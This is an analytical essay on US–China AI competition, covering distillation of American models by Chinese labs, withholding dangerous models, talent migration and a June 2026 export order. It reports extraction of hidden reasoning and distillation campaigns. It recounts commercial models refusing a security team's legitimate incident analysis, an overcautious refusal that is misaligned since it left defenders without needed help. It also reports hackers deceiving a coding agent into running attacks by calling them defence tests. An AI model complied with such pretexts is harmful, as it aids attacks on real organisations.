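Published research is the cheapest way to get more work from the same chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that vLLM, a free program for running language models, lets the same chips handle two to four times as much work. Restricting access to a model doesn't stop rivals from using methods that are already public. American laboratories could stop publishing new methods, but they would then learn less from each other.

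Open weights give a rival a finished model to start from. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, by the newsletter writer aiproem, describes a view that DeepSeek supplies the rest of the Chinese industry with a nearly frontier-level base model, and that other companies close the remaining gap through post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems. An American laboratory that keeps its own weights closed cannot stop DeepSeek from publishing.

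New staff bring knowledge of which experiments worked and which failed. Restricting access to models does not stop this, so a government that wants to prevent it has to restrict the researchers themselves. Laboratories can also buy training material, such as simulated tasks that score a model's attempts automatically. A withheld model could also be stolen, so withholding it protects a lead only as far as the laboratory can secure its computers.

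Distillation is the route that access restrictions affect most directly. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that it deserves particular attention because it plausibly contributes a lot to Chinese models and is comparatively fixable. They distinguish what Chinese laboratories achieve with their own compute, talent and data from what those laboratories derive from the United States. The distinction matters for Amodei's proposed slowdown, which would hold back only the Chinese laboratories that depend on American models.

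### How distillation works

A company that owns both the stronger model (the teacher) and the weaker one (the student) can train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word. An outsider usually sees only the words the teacher outputs, so it sends the teacher many questions and discards the bad answers. It then trains the student to give a high probability to each word of the remaining answers.

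This saves compute because the student copies good solutions instead of having to find them. A model that learns difficult programming by trial and error may need hundreds of attempts at a problem, most of which fail, while the student gets a successful attempt from a single answer. A full worked solution teaches it more than the result alone, so American companies have good reason to hide their models' detailed reasoning.

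Distillation cannot replace the rest of training. Anthropic attributes about 23 million exchanges with its models to Moonshot. If we assume for illustration that each contained 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments), the exchanges would total 46 billion tokens. Large models typically learn from more than ten trillion tokens in their main phase of training, so the exchanges would be less than 0.5% of that. Moonshot would still need the chips for the main phase.

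Outsiders also cannot distil a model that they cannot use. Tang Jie, the chief scientist of Zhipu AI, warns in eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* that the gap may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models. But a laboratory that keeps a model in-house gives up the revenue from selling access, and if a competitor releases a model that is nearly as good, rivals can distil that one instead.

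### What the laboratories alleged and did

Anthropic calls the Chinese campaigns "distillation attacks" and counts them, along with loopholes in the chip controls, among the reasons Chinese laboratories have stayed close. In September 2026 it disclosed nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (The News International, *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts*, 2026). It attributed more than 23 million of these to Moonshot and 3.4 million to Z.ai (Radar Digital, *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models*, 2026). If the three companies account for all the exchanges, Alibaba's share would be about 170 million.

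Chinese developers seem to have trained their models on output from OpenAI's models too. Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) cites a report that Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash benefited from distilling GPT-6 Astra. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), Reuters later reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output to train Chinese ones.

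Moonshot disputes that distillation explains how good Kimi K3 is, and credits its own changes to the model's architecture. Its claim has some outside support. Kimi K3 ranked first on a coding leaderboard run by the company Arena, ahead of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, told The Information that this challenged the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones. If Kimi K3 was distilled from the models it outranked, some of its coding ability must have come from elsewhere, though distillation may still have contributed a great deal.

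Anthropic can count the exchanges because it has the records, but it made the attributions itself and competes with the companies it accuses. The counts and the documents that Reuters reviewed make it very likely that distillation is widespread. It is much less clear how much of the Chinese models' ability comes from distillation, since the counts do not measure improvement. Distillation is not illegal, as Reuters notes, and developers in other countries use it too. American companies mostly have to rely on their terms of service and technical defences.

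Those defences improved in 2026. Radar Digital reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier exchanges succeeded 54% of the time with GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. That makes the most useful training material much harder to get. Customers still receive the final answers and can train on them until the company detects and blocks their accounts.

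The defences may already be slowing Chinese laboratories. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the model is late, partly because of the safeguards against distillation. This explanation comes from one anonymous person, and a model this large (about three trillion parameters) can be late for many reasons. In the meantime, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, and says its new design lets it match models three to four times as large.

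Moonshot's response shows that the barrier is incomplete. When the company had trouble getting data from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, it turned to Google's and Meta's, according to one of Reuters' sources. A laboratory that protects its own model well may therefore drive distillers to a competitor's model, and the country's lead depends on the least protected model that is still worth copying.

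The US government has stronger tools than the companies do, but they are less precise. The export-control order that suspended access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would have stopped anyone from distilling the model, but it also shut out ordinary customers. The November rule on remote access affects distillation less directly, through the chips a laboratory needs to train on the millions of answers it has collected.

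### The forecast of a nine-month gap

DeepSeek's researchers made the estimate internally, and The News International gives no calculation behind it. The starting range of three to six months matches what the company said about its V4 model in a public technical paper, quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The researchers know better than outsiders how much their work owes to American models. They know much less about unreleased American models, so the true gap could be wider both before and after a cut-off.

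Their estimate also assumes that distillation stops completely, which looks unlikely while Moonshot can switch between American companies, but it leaves out the new limits on chips. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, links a gap of up to nine months to both export controls and the distillation crackdown. Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, expects that chips alone could widen the gap over the next two years as American companies adopt more powerful Nvidia processors. Sun says Chinese chips can run some models, but training frontier models requires the most advanced processors (EconoTimes, *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten*, 2026). Tencent has said its next model will be late, and Alibaba plans to train its next one on Chinese chips.

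Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute, according to The Business Times. That alone could add about three months to its average lag, if each new model is three months behind at release and falls another month behind every month until the next one. With six months between releases, the lag runs from three months to nine and averages six. With a year between them, it runs from three to 15 and averages nine. Smaller upgrades, and releases by other Chinese laboratories, would keep the national gap below these figures.

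Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. Its next major model, K4, may not arrive until mid-2027. A gap of around nine months between US and Chinese models is therefore plausible during 2027 if the chip rule holds and the defences against distillation keep working. That would not be unusual, since Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and by 14 at most.

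### Whom withholding delays

A government may also withhold a dangerous model so that defenders can fix flaws in software before attackers find them, which is why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models when this works. The attackers who matter most are sophisticated ones, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group. The defenders are the many organisations that maintain and protect software. While the model is withheld, both groups look for another model that can do the same job.

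The model gives each group a rate at which it finds one, *λ*S for sophisticated adversaries and *λ*D for defenders. The average wait is 1/*λ* years. Several routes can contribute to a rate, including distillation, theft and foreign open weights, and Commey adds them together. Earlier access counts for more than later access, by a discount rate *ρ*. The total discounted time for which a group has a substitute is then

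*A* = *λ* / (*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)).

*A* rises with *λ*, so withholding delays adversaries more than defenders only if adversaries find substitutes more slowly (*λ*S < *λ*D). If they find substitutes faster, withholding gives them an advantage. In Commey's baseline, which uses illustrative rather than measured values, adversaries wait about 1.05 years for an adequate model and defenders about 1.43, so withholding would leave defenders without one for about four and a half months longer than adversaries.

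That does not make release the better policy. People with few resources may have almost no chance of finding a substitute, so an open release permanently gives them nearly all of the model's power to do harm. The full analysis compares this harm with the benefits of wide access, including the extra protection that more defenders provide.

Commey compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing open weights with safeguards is best in 44% of them, giving selected defenders the model first and releasing it later in 31%, permanent controlled access in 18%, and releasing open weights with minimal restrictions in 7%. These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on which values Commey allows. With a wider range of assumptions, controlled access is best in 32% of combinations, almost as often as open weights with safeguards.

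The case for withholding a model is weaker against a state that already has an adequate substitute, whether it built it, stole it or downloaded it from a foreign laboratory. Withholding then leaves that state's capability unchanged but may deprive the country's own defenders of a useful tool. Commey concludes that control is justified in this case only if it prevents enough misuse by others and irreversible harm to outweigh what defenders lose. Chip controls can slow a rival in training its next model, but they cannot stop it from publishing one it has already trained.

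Restrictions on models can hinder defenders, as they did in the response to the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident in July 2026. Hugging Face's security team tried to use commercial frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused because the material contained real attack code. The team finished the work on its own machines with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such refusals happen.

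How far Commey's conclusion applies to the United States and China depends on what counts as adequate. A Chinese model several months behind may be good enough to write malicious software but unable to find the flaws that the newest American model can. Withholding the American model does delay China during those months. An organisation that can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model, but recommends at least 64 AI processors to run it, which a state agency can afford and a small hospital cannot.

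Commey's model also gives the chance that selected defenders are ready before an adversary finds a substitute. If defenders need *d* months on average and the adversary needs *a*, the chance is *a*/(*a* + *d*), provided the withholding lasts long enough. Commey's illustrative value for *d* is just under five months. Using the present model gap of about three and a half months as *a*, the chance would be 42%. With a nine-month gap, it would be 65%. These figures are only rough because, as Commey warns, the gap between release dates differs from the time an adversary needs. They still suggest that withholding and chip controls support each other, because slowing the adversary gives defenders more time to prepare.

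Commey measures security, and a country could do better on that measure while losing its lead, or do worse while keeping it. But the same approach can show how much of the lead depends on distillation. If the gap would grow from three months to nine without distillation, then distillation accounts for two-thirds of the rate at which Chinese laboratories catch up. If it would grow from six months to nine, distillation accounts for one-third. This calculation assumes that each way of catching up works without the others. A laboratory may need both a good base model and good training data, and losing either could delay it by more than the calculation suggests.

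### Whether the controls made Chinese models efficient and open

Jin and colleagues argue that American restrictions slowed China down and are also associated with a shift towards AI that needs less compute and that anyone can download and adapt. If the restrictions caused this shift, they helped create substitutes that make withholding models less effective.

Part of the evidence comes from GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Jin and colleagues counted forks, the copies developers make of a project to work on themselves, in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the chip controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the series the researchers associate with China, or about one extra fork a week for every seven projects. The American series rose by only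 0.012. They also compared these projects with others unrelated to language models, to allow for general changes in developer activity.

The data do not record where the developers live, so Jin and colleagues assign every fork made before 6 p.m. to China and every later one to the United States. If these hours are in Universal Time, as in GitHub's public records, the Chinese series also includes forks made during the working day in India and Europe and the morning on the American east coast. Other events could also have caused some of the increase. DeepSeek released its V3 model on 26 December 2024, less than four weeks after the last set of controls, and a popular new model attracts forks even without new controls.

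Jin and colleagues also counted papers on efficiency, such as those on compressing models or running them on small devices. China's count rose relative to the American count after the October 2022 controls. But they didn't measure these papers as a share of all AI research. China's output of AI papers was growing quickly, so its count could have risen even if its researchers were no more interested in efficiency than before.

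Other evidence better supports the link between controls and efficiency. DeepSeek trained V3 and its successor R1 on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls, so its engineers had to work within the limits those controls set. Chan gives the example of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which stores its weights as four-bit numbers. This degrades a model's performance somewhat but makes it much cheaper to run. American laboratories use such methods too, but Chan considers efficiency far more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity".

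It is harder to show that the controls made Chinese laboratories publish their weights. Jin and colleagues note that both governments promoted open-source AI before the chip controls, and they trace China's support for open innovation to its "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015. Meta, which faced no American chip ban, published the weights of Llama 3.1 because it expected to gain from a widely used model. Chinese companies have the same commercial reason to publish theirs. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes how low prices and open weights bring in users, whose improvements attract more. Developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family by March 2026.

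A chip shortage could still strengthen that reason, because a laboratory without enough chips to serve customers worldwide can publish its model and let them run it on their own machines. The controls probably made Chinese laboratories more efficient and may have made openness more attractive, but Chinese companies would probably have released many open models anyway. Lifting the controls would not allow anyone to withdraw the models already released, and it would give the laboratories more compute to train the next ones.

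## Where AI researchers go when countries restrict them

Researchers take what they know with them when they move, and the United States and China now restrict people as well as chips and models. The United States has made it harder and more expensive for foreigners to study and work there, and China has begun to control when its leading AI experts may travel.

Most Chinese AI researchers who had settled in the United States have stayed. The larger change is that more of China's best AI graduates now make their careers in China, and this was well under way before the restrictions of 2026. Accounts of a Chinese "brain drain" often mix up whether Chinese researchers working in the United States stay there, whether senior people go home, and whether students leave China at all.

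### Researchers already in the United States

The best evidence on who stays comes from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), which began with an older sample of 675 researchers who had papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were doing research at American institutions. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries.

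They had plenty of reasons to leave during those six years. The US government restricted student visas, prosecutors charged some Chinese researchers in cases that often collapsed, and the pandemic cut travel between the US and China. Even so, most of the 87 have settled careers. Forty-one work for companies and 40 are professors.

Although only ten researchers left, their departures may matter because of what they did next. One was Yang Zhilin, the founder of Moonshot. Apple wanted to hire him when he finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, but he returned to China to start a company (The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026)). Of the others, one founded a start-up, two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

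The sample of 100 is also small. If it was random, the true share going to China could be anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Everyone in the sample had reached the United States by 2019, so the study cannot show how newer arrivals behave.

SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, a brief from a Stanford University centre on the Chinese economy, covers Chinese nationals with American doctorates in science and engineering, not only AI. More than 90% of those who graduated in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later. Among more recent graduates, about 83% were still there in 2023, so the share who leave has nearly doubled.

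People's stated plans are a poor guide to where they will go. *Coming Home*, Kim's blog post for the Institute for China-America Studies, cites a 2024 survey in which Chinese graduate students in the United States were about evenly split between staying and returning. If these students behave like past graduates, many of those who plan to return will not.

### Senior people who go home

The Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, seems at first to contradict Sheehan and Zhuang. Johnston and Zegart looked up the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers and found career histories for 271. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Thirteen researchers had spent five years or more in the United States, and most of them had also returned to China.

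The two results are compatible because Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America and tracked where they went, while Johnston and Zegart started with people who had written papers with a Chinese company. For example, 100 of 1,000 Chinese researchers in the United States might go home. If a Beijing laboratory hires 20 of them and writes papers with five of the people who stayed, 80% of its internationally mobile authors will be in China, although only 10% of the original group returned. The 70.3% figure therefore doesn't show how likely a Chinese researcher in the United States is to leave.

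The study is more useful as evidence of how much DeepSeek depends on American training. The 80 authors who had been affiliated with an American institution at some point were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. But 145 of the 271 authors, or 53.5%, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, as had ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven papers. DeepSeek has clearly gained from American universities, but it could probably staff a capable laboratory without them. The study covers one unusually successful company, which may have hired differently from its competitors.

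Returns to China have also increased among scientists outside AI. The SCCEI brief describes a working paper by Ru, Tang, Yeung and Zhou, who examined more than 600,000 papers in leading journals from 2003 to 2022. They guessed authors' ethnicity from their names and counted a return whenever an ethnically Chinese scientist's affiliation moved from abroad to China. They found 31 returns in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. The number of Chinese scientists abroad who could return also grew, so these counts alone don't show that each scientist became more likely to return. The journals cover chemistry, physics and the life sciences, so the data omit most AI research, which appears at conferences.

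The study also found that when a scientist in China first wrote a paper with a returnee, a citation-based measure of the quality of that scientist's work rose by about 8% that year and 15% after three years. Scientists who had never worked with a returnee also did better at institutions that had more of them. This is weaker evidence that returnees help, since an improving university may both attract returnees and produce better work without them.

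Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024), in *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, doubt that the United States loses as much as people think when scientists return to China. They cite a study of a Chinese programme that offers young scientists money to come home. Those who accepted typically ranked in the top 15% of their peers by output, while those who refused ranked in the top 10%. Another study found that scientists in the programme published 30% fewer papers after they returned. Both findings could be consistent with those of Ru and colleagues, because a returnee who has to set up a laboratory and train students may write less while the people around them write better papers. The training probably matters more for China's position in AI than the returnee's own papers. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society similarly argues in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus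 of Chinese academics from US* (2026) that researchers take tacit knowledge with them, such as a sense of which questions are worth asking.

Some Chinese researchers return home for family reasons rather than because of American policy. In the survey Kim cites, rejoining family was the most common main reason for returning, given by 41% of the Chinese graduate students who planned to do so. China's one-child policy left many people now in their thirties and forties as the only child of ageing parents, and easier visas would not change that.

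### Students who make their careers in China

The largest change is in where leading researchers work. For the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang began with the 25,677 people with papers at NeurIPS 2025. They traced more than 10,000 of them from first degree to current employer, using career histories that the researchers had entered themselves (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). In 2025, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022, the United States had led China by 46% to 27%.

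The next table covers only researchers who took their first degree in China. The 2019 figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang. The 2022 and 2025 figures for China come from Ma and Yang's study, as reported in Stan and Huxiu's *Where Do the World's Young People Want to Do Research?* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site. The 2022 and 2025 figures for the United States are estimates that combine the American share of all researchers with the share of researchers based in America who had Chinese first degrees. That second share was 38% in 2022, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, and rose by about four percentage points by 2025.

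| NeurIPS conference | Researchers with a first degree from China | Of these, in China | Of these, in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 37% | 56% |
| 2022 | 46% | 57% | about 38% |
| 2025 | 57% | 69% | about 25% |

The samples differ in size and method, and the 2019 figures include people still studying, so small differences in the results mean little. But the share of these researchers working or studying in the United States fell from more than half to about a quarter in six years, which is too large a drop for the sampling differences to explain.

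Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of leading researchers who had both studied and worked in China, which rose from 26% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. If the share of China's graduates working in China had stayed at 57%, the 2025 figure would have been 32%. So about half of the rise came from China's universities producing more of the world's leading researchers, and the rest from more of those graduates working in China. Even a very generous American visa policy could have affected only the part of the rise that came from where graduates worked.

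The same calculation shows that about 95% of the leading researchers in China took their first degree there. China has introduced a visa for foreign scientists and offered large grants, but The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one had moved the other way. While the United States can recruit from the whole world, China still relies almost entirely on its own graduates, though it has so many that this is less of a handicap than it would be for a smaller country.

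The data have two other limits. The 69% working in China includes people who studied abroad and came back, so it doesn't give the share who never left. A count of conference papers also misses people who don't publish. American laboratories keep much of their best work secret, while Chinese ones publish more of theirs. Google was the largest employer in the 2022 study, and Peking and Tsinghua universities now rank first and second. Some of that change may be because Google's researchers publish less, rather than because they left.

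The secretive laboratories appear to rely on Chinese researchers. According to a leaked list that Damien Ma cited in the Washington Post, half the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. He also cited an analysis by The Economist that found that 15% of the contributors to GPT-5 had at least one degree from a Chinese university. That is far below the roughly 42% that conference data suggest for the country as a whole, so dependence may vary a lot between laboratories.

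Chinese students began to turn away from study abroad before Trump's second term. The South China Morning Post reports that 28% of Tsinghua's undergraduates went abroad for further study in 2017 but only 14% in 2022. Pandemic travel rules explain part of that fall. Slashdot's *Chinese Student Enrollment in US Universities Continues Multi-Year Decline*, which summarises an article in The Economist, gives 372,000 Chinese students at American universities in 2019–20 and 277,000 in 2023–24, a drop of a quarter. Students had other reasons to stay, including the cost of American degrees and the growing number of good research jobs in China.

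The decline appears to be continuing. According to Huxiu, international applications for American doctorates starting in 2026–27 fell by 21% and student visas by 23%. At one American physics department, applications from China fell by 26% in a year while domestic applications rose by nearly 10% (Physics Today's *The US is losing appeal for international students*). Because a doctorate takes about five years, most of the effect on American laboratories will come in the early 2030s.

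### What the United States restricts

American restrictions fall mainly on people at the start of their careers. In May 2025 the State Department announced an "aggressive" effort to revoke the visas of Chinese students in "critical fields" or with connections to the Communist Party. Kim notes that the administration then imposed a $100,000 fee on applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers, and Stan reports that it has also proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas. Huxiu reports a third charge for foreign graduates who want to work for one to three years after an American degree. They would pay $100,000, with $70,000 due first and $30,000 later.

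A frontier laboratory can afford such fees for a researcher it badly wants. A university hiring a postdoctoral researcher or a start-up with little money often cannot, and few new graduates could pay the fees themselves. The fees are therefore likely to keep out few famous researchers and mainly reduce the number of junior researchers who could become the next famous ones. Cuts to research funding have a similar effect. BusinessWorld's *Trump visa cuts and tariff hikes turn more Chinese students away* describes a Chinese biology student in Chicago who began to look at other countries after her university lost funding and postponed her doctoral place.

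Export law can also keep foreigners away from particular models. Showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export, so an order like the one Washington issued for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 could stop a laboratory's own foreign employees from working on a model unless the laboratory obtained a licence. The law treats permanent residents like citizens, so the restriction would again affect more recent arrivals. If, for example, 42% of a laboratory's researchers came from China and a quarter of those were on temporary visas, the laboratory would have to take about a tenth of its researchers off the model without a licence, before counting anyone from India or Europe.

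The argument for such a bar is that Beijing may press Chinese nationals to pass on secrets, a danger Harris and Harris describe. If that is common, losing a tenth of the staff may be justified. But a test based on nationality excludes many loyal people and misses spies of other nationalities, including Americans. In a March 2026 brief, the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a less confrontational foreign policy, calls broad exclusion by nationality strategic self-harm. It would keep education and basic research open and protect only clearly defined sensitive areas. That distinction is easier to draw at a university than inside a frontier laboratory, where a new training method may be both basic research and a commercial secret.

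General suspicion can drive researchers away even when no rule bars them. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which began in 2018 and targeted technology theft, led to investigations of many academics of Chinese descent. Kim reports that departures of such scientists from the United States then rose by 75%. About 900 left in 2010, 48% of them for China, and 2,621 left in 2021, 67% of them for China. The number leaving for China therefore rose from about 430 a year to about 1,760, though the pandemic and better jobs in China also contributed. The United States also got less from some of the scientists who stayed. In a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent, 45% avoided applying for federal grants.

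### What China restricts

China's travel restrictions apply to people who have already succeeded in their fields. For years it has limited foreign travel by nuclear scientists, some academics and executives at state companies. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that officials have extended these limits to private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Some AI engineers already had to report their travel plans, and now selected founders, researchers and executives need approval before they go abroad. Officials choose people by how important they seem to the country, regardless of rank or employer. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian site that summarises later Bloomberg reporting, dates the start of the limits on private companies to early 2026.

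In September officials began extending the travel restrictions to families. Newtalk's *Afraid They Will All Run to America?* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the same Bloomberg story, says that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need permission even for short trips. This is not a complete ban, and it is unclear how many families it affects. Officials presumably think a researcher is more likely to come back from a conference if their family is at home.

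China's new exit rules took effect on 15 September. People who break its technology export rules may now be unable to leave if officials think they have endangered the country's "industrial or technological security". Those who commit offences abroad can face a ban of six months to three years after they return. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) quotes Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore, who thinks officials can easily adjust such vague terms. A researcher cannot be sure in advance whether a talk at a foreign university or a job offer from Google would count as endangering that security.

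Companies that try to leave face restrictions too. Manus, an AI company that began in China, moved to Singapore, and Meta then bought it for $2 billion. Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase and, according to the Financial Times, stopped two of Manus's founders from leaving China while it investigated. Beijing also limited American investment in sensitive technology companies. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* notes that rules on foreign investment that took effect on 1 July 2026 also restrict sending technical staff abroad.

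Before the Manus case, founders could hope to build a company cheaply in China and later move it somewhere acceptable to American investors. They now know that Beijing may reverse a sale to a foreign buyer even after the company has moved. Some will give up on foreign buyers and stay, which is what Beijing wants. Others may start their next company in Singapore or California, so that the government has nothing in China to claim.

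### Whether exit limits keep talent

Exit limits can stop an established researcher from joining an American laboratory. But they also encourage ambitious students to leave before officials notice them, a risk that Bloomberg's report raises. And they discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning, since they might not be able to leave again.

A rough calculation suggests that an exit ban could lose China about as many researchers as it keeps. On the 2025 figures, of every 100 leading researchers who began in China, 69 work there and 31 work abroad. If 5% of the 69 would otherwise leave over the next six years (an invented figure), a perfect ban would keep three or four people. If the 31 abroad behaved like Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, about three would return in the same period. A ban that deterred all three would cancel nearly the whole gain, even if no student left early because of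 it. It would be unlikely to deter all of them, though, since family and the chance to run a laboratory would still draw some home.

Exit limits keep researchers whom officials already know and who are useful immediately. The students who leave early have yet to prove themselves, and their absence may not matter to China for ten years. Exit limits therefore make more sense for a government that expects the next few years to decide the competition than for one that expects it to last decades. This fits poorly with the long-term approach Chan attributes to Chinese policymakers, though security officials may have had more influence on this decision than those responsible for industry.

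The figures in the table suggest that Beijing had little need for such limits. Better jobs, research budgets and the chance to found a company raised the share of Chinese-educated researchers working in China from 37% to 69% before private-sector staff needed permission to travel. Lee says Silicon Valley still often pays two or three times as much as China's large technology companies. But Chinese AI and chip companies are giving engineers shares to keep them, according to Stan, and this makes staying more attractive without making people afraid to come home.

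China may also lose some of what its researchers learn abroad. Hannas and colleagues describe a decades-old Chinese policy of getting help from scientists overseas through visits, joint posts and shared projects. They argue that China may gain more from some of these scientists while they remain in America. A travel approval system makes such contact harder from the Chinese side. *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) quotes an analyst, identified as Li, who expects founders and elite researchers to keep finding ways to move while students and mid-career engineers become less mobile. "What stops moving is the tacit layer," Li said. The country that is behind has more to learn from such contact, so China would probably lose more than America.

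It is too early to measure these effects, because the limits are less than a year old and the careers in Ma and Yang's study predate them. The clearest sign that the limits were pushing people out would be a rise in the share of Chinese graduates who go abroad for a first job or a doctorate. American visa rules could hide that rise by diverting them to Singapore or Europe.

### The case of Qian Xuesen

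Critics of American restrictions often cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States expelled. Qian came from China to study in 1935, worked at the California Institute of Technology and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the Second World War he advised the American military. In 1950 the government withdrew his security clearance because it suspected him of having been a communist, which he denied. Unable to continue much of his work, he tried to return to China, but officials detained him and then confined him to the Los Angeles area for five years. In 1955 the government sent him to China during negotiations over American prisoners. He then led the development of Chinese missiles, and in 1966 China successfully tested one with a nuclear warhead.

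The United States first barred Qian from sensitive research, then stopped him from leaving for five years in the hope that his knowledge would go out of date. He was still useful to China, partly because he brought experience of organising research as well as technical knowledge. His case shows that one expelled scientist can help a rival a great deal, even after a delay of several years.

Qian's case doesn't show how often scientists who lose their clearances go on to help a rival country. People remember him because of what he did afterwards, while a scientist who lost a clearance and then taught for 30 years would probably be forgotten. The case also doesn't show how much later China would have had missiles without him, because Soviet engineers supplied designs and training in the late 1950s and other Chinese scientists had also come home from abroad.

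Qian also mattered more to China's rocket programme than any one researcher is likely to matter to its AI industry today. In 1955 hardly anyone else in China had his experience, whereas Moonshot and DeepSeek can recruit from thousands of researchers, many of whom have never worked outside China. Qian helped China build missiles that could threaten American forces, but the United States stayed far ahead in missile technology for decades after he left.

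## What allies and other countries do when access is restricted

For 18 days in June 2026 the US government barred all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from using two of the best American AI models. Allied governments protested, and several promised to depend less on American technology. The European Union nevertheless joined an American supply-chain alliance while the ban was in force. So far allies have mostly looked for fallbacks, partly because nobody outside the United States and China makes a model as good.

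### The order of June 2026

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that defend software, through its Project Glasswing programme. The think tank CEPA notes that the American and British governments reviewed Fable 5 before its release.

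On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, abroad or in the United States, could use either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models kept working. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the measure as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

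That Sunday a group of cybersecurity experts and executives, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the order. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories and the Associated Press more than 100. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports their argument that the Mythos models were good, but not uniquely good, at finding and exploiting flaws, and that Chinese models were only months behind. They argued that taking such tools away from defenders without a good reason would therefore help America's adversaries.

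The leaders of the G7, a group of large democracies, met in France the same week. Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relays a New York Post report in which an unnamed American official called exemptions for other countries "completely illogical". They would be illogical if any foreign user might pass the models' output to an enemy, but the order shut out people at Britain's AI Security Institute who had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards.

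The Commerce Department began easing its controls on 26 June, when it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing waited longer for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated their access with the government.

### The official reasons and what stayed unexplained

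Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes such use of an earlier model. In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers, whom it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The hackers had falsely presented the attacks to the model as tests of defences.

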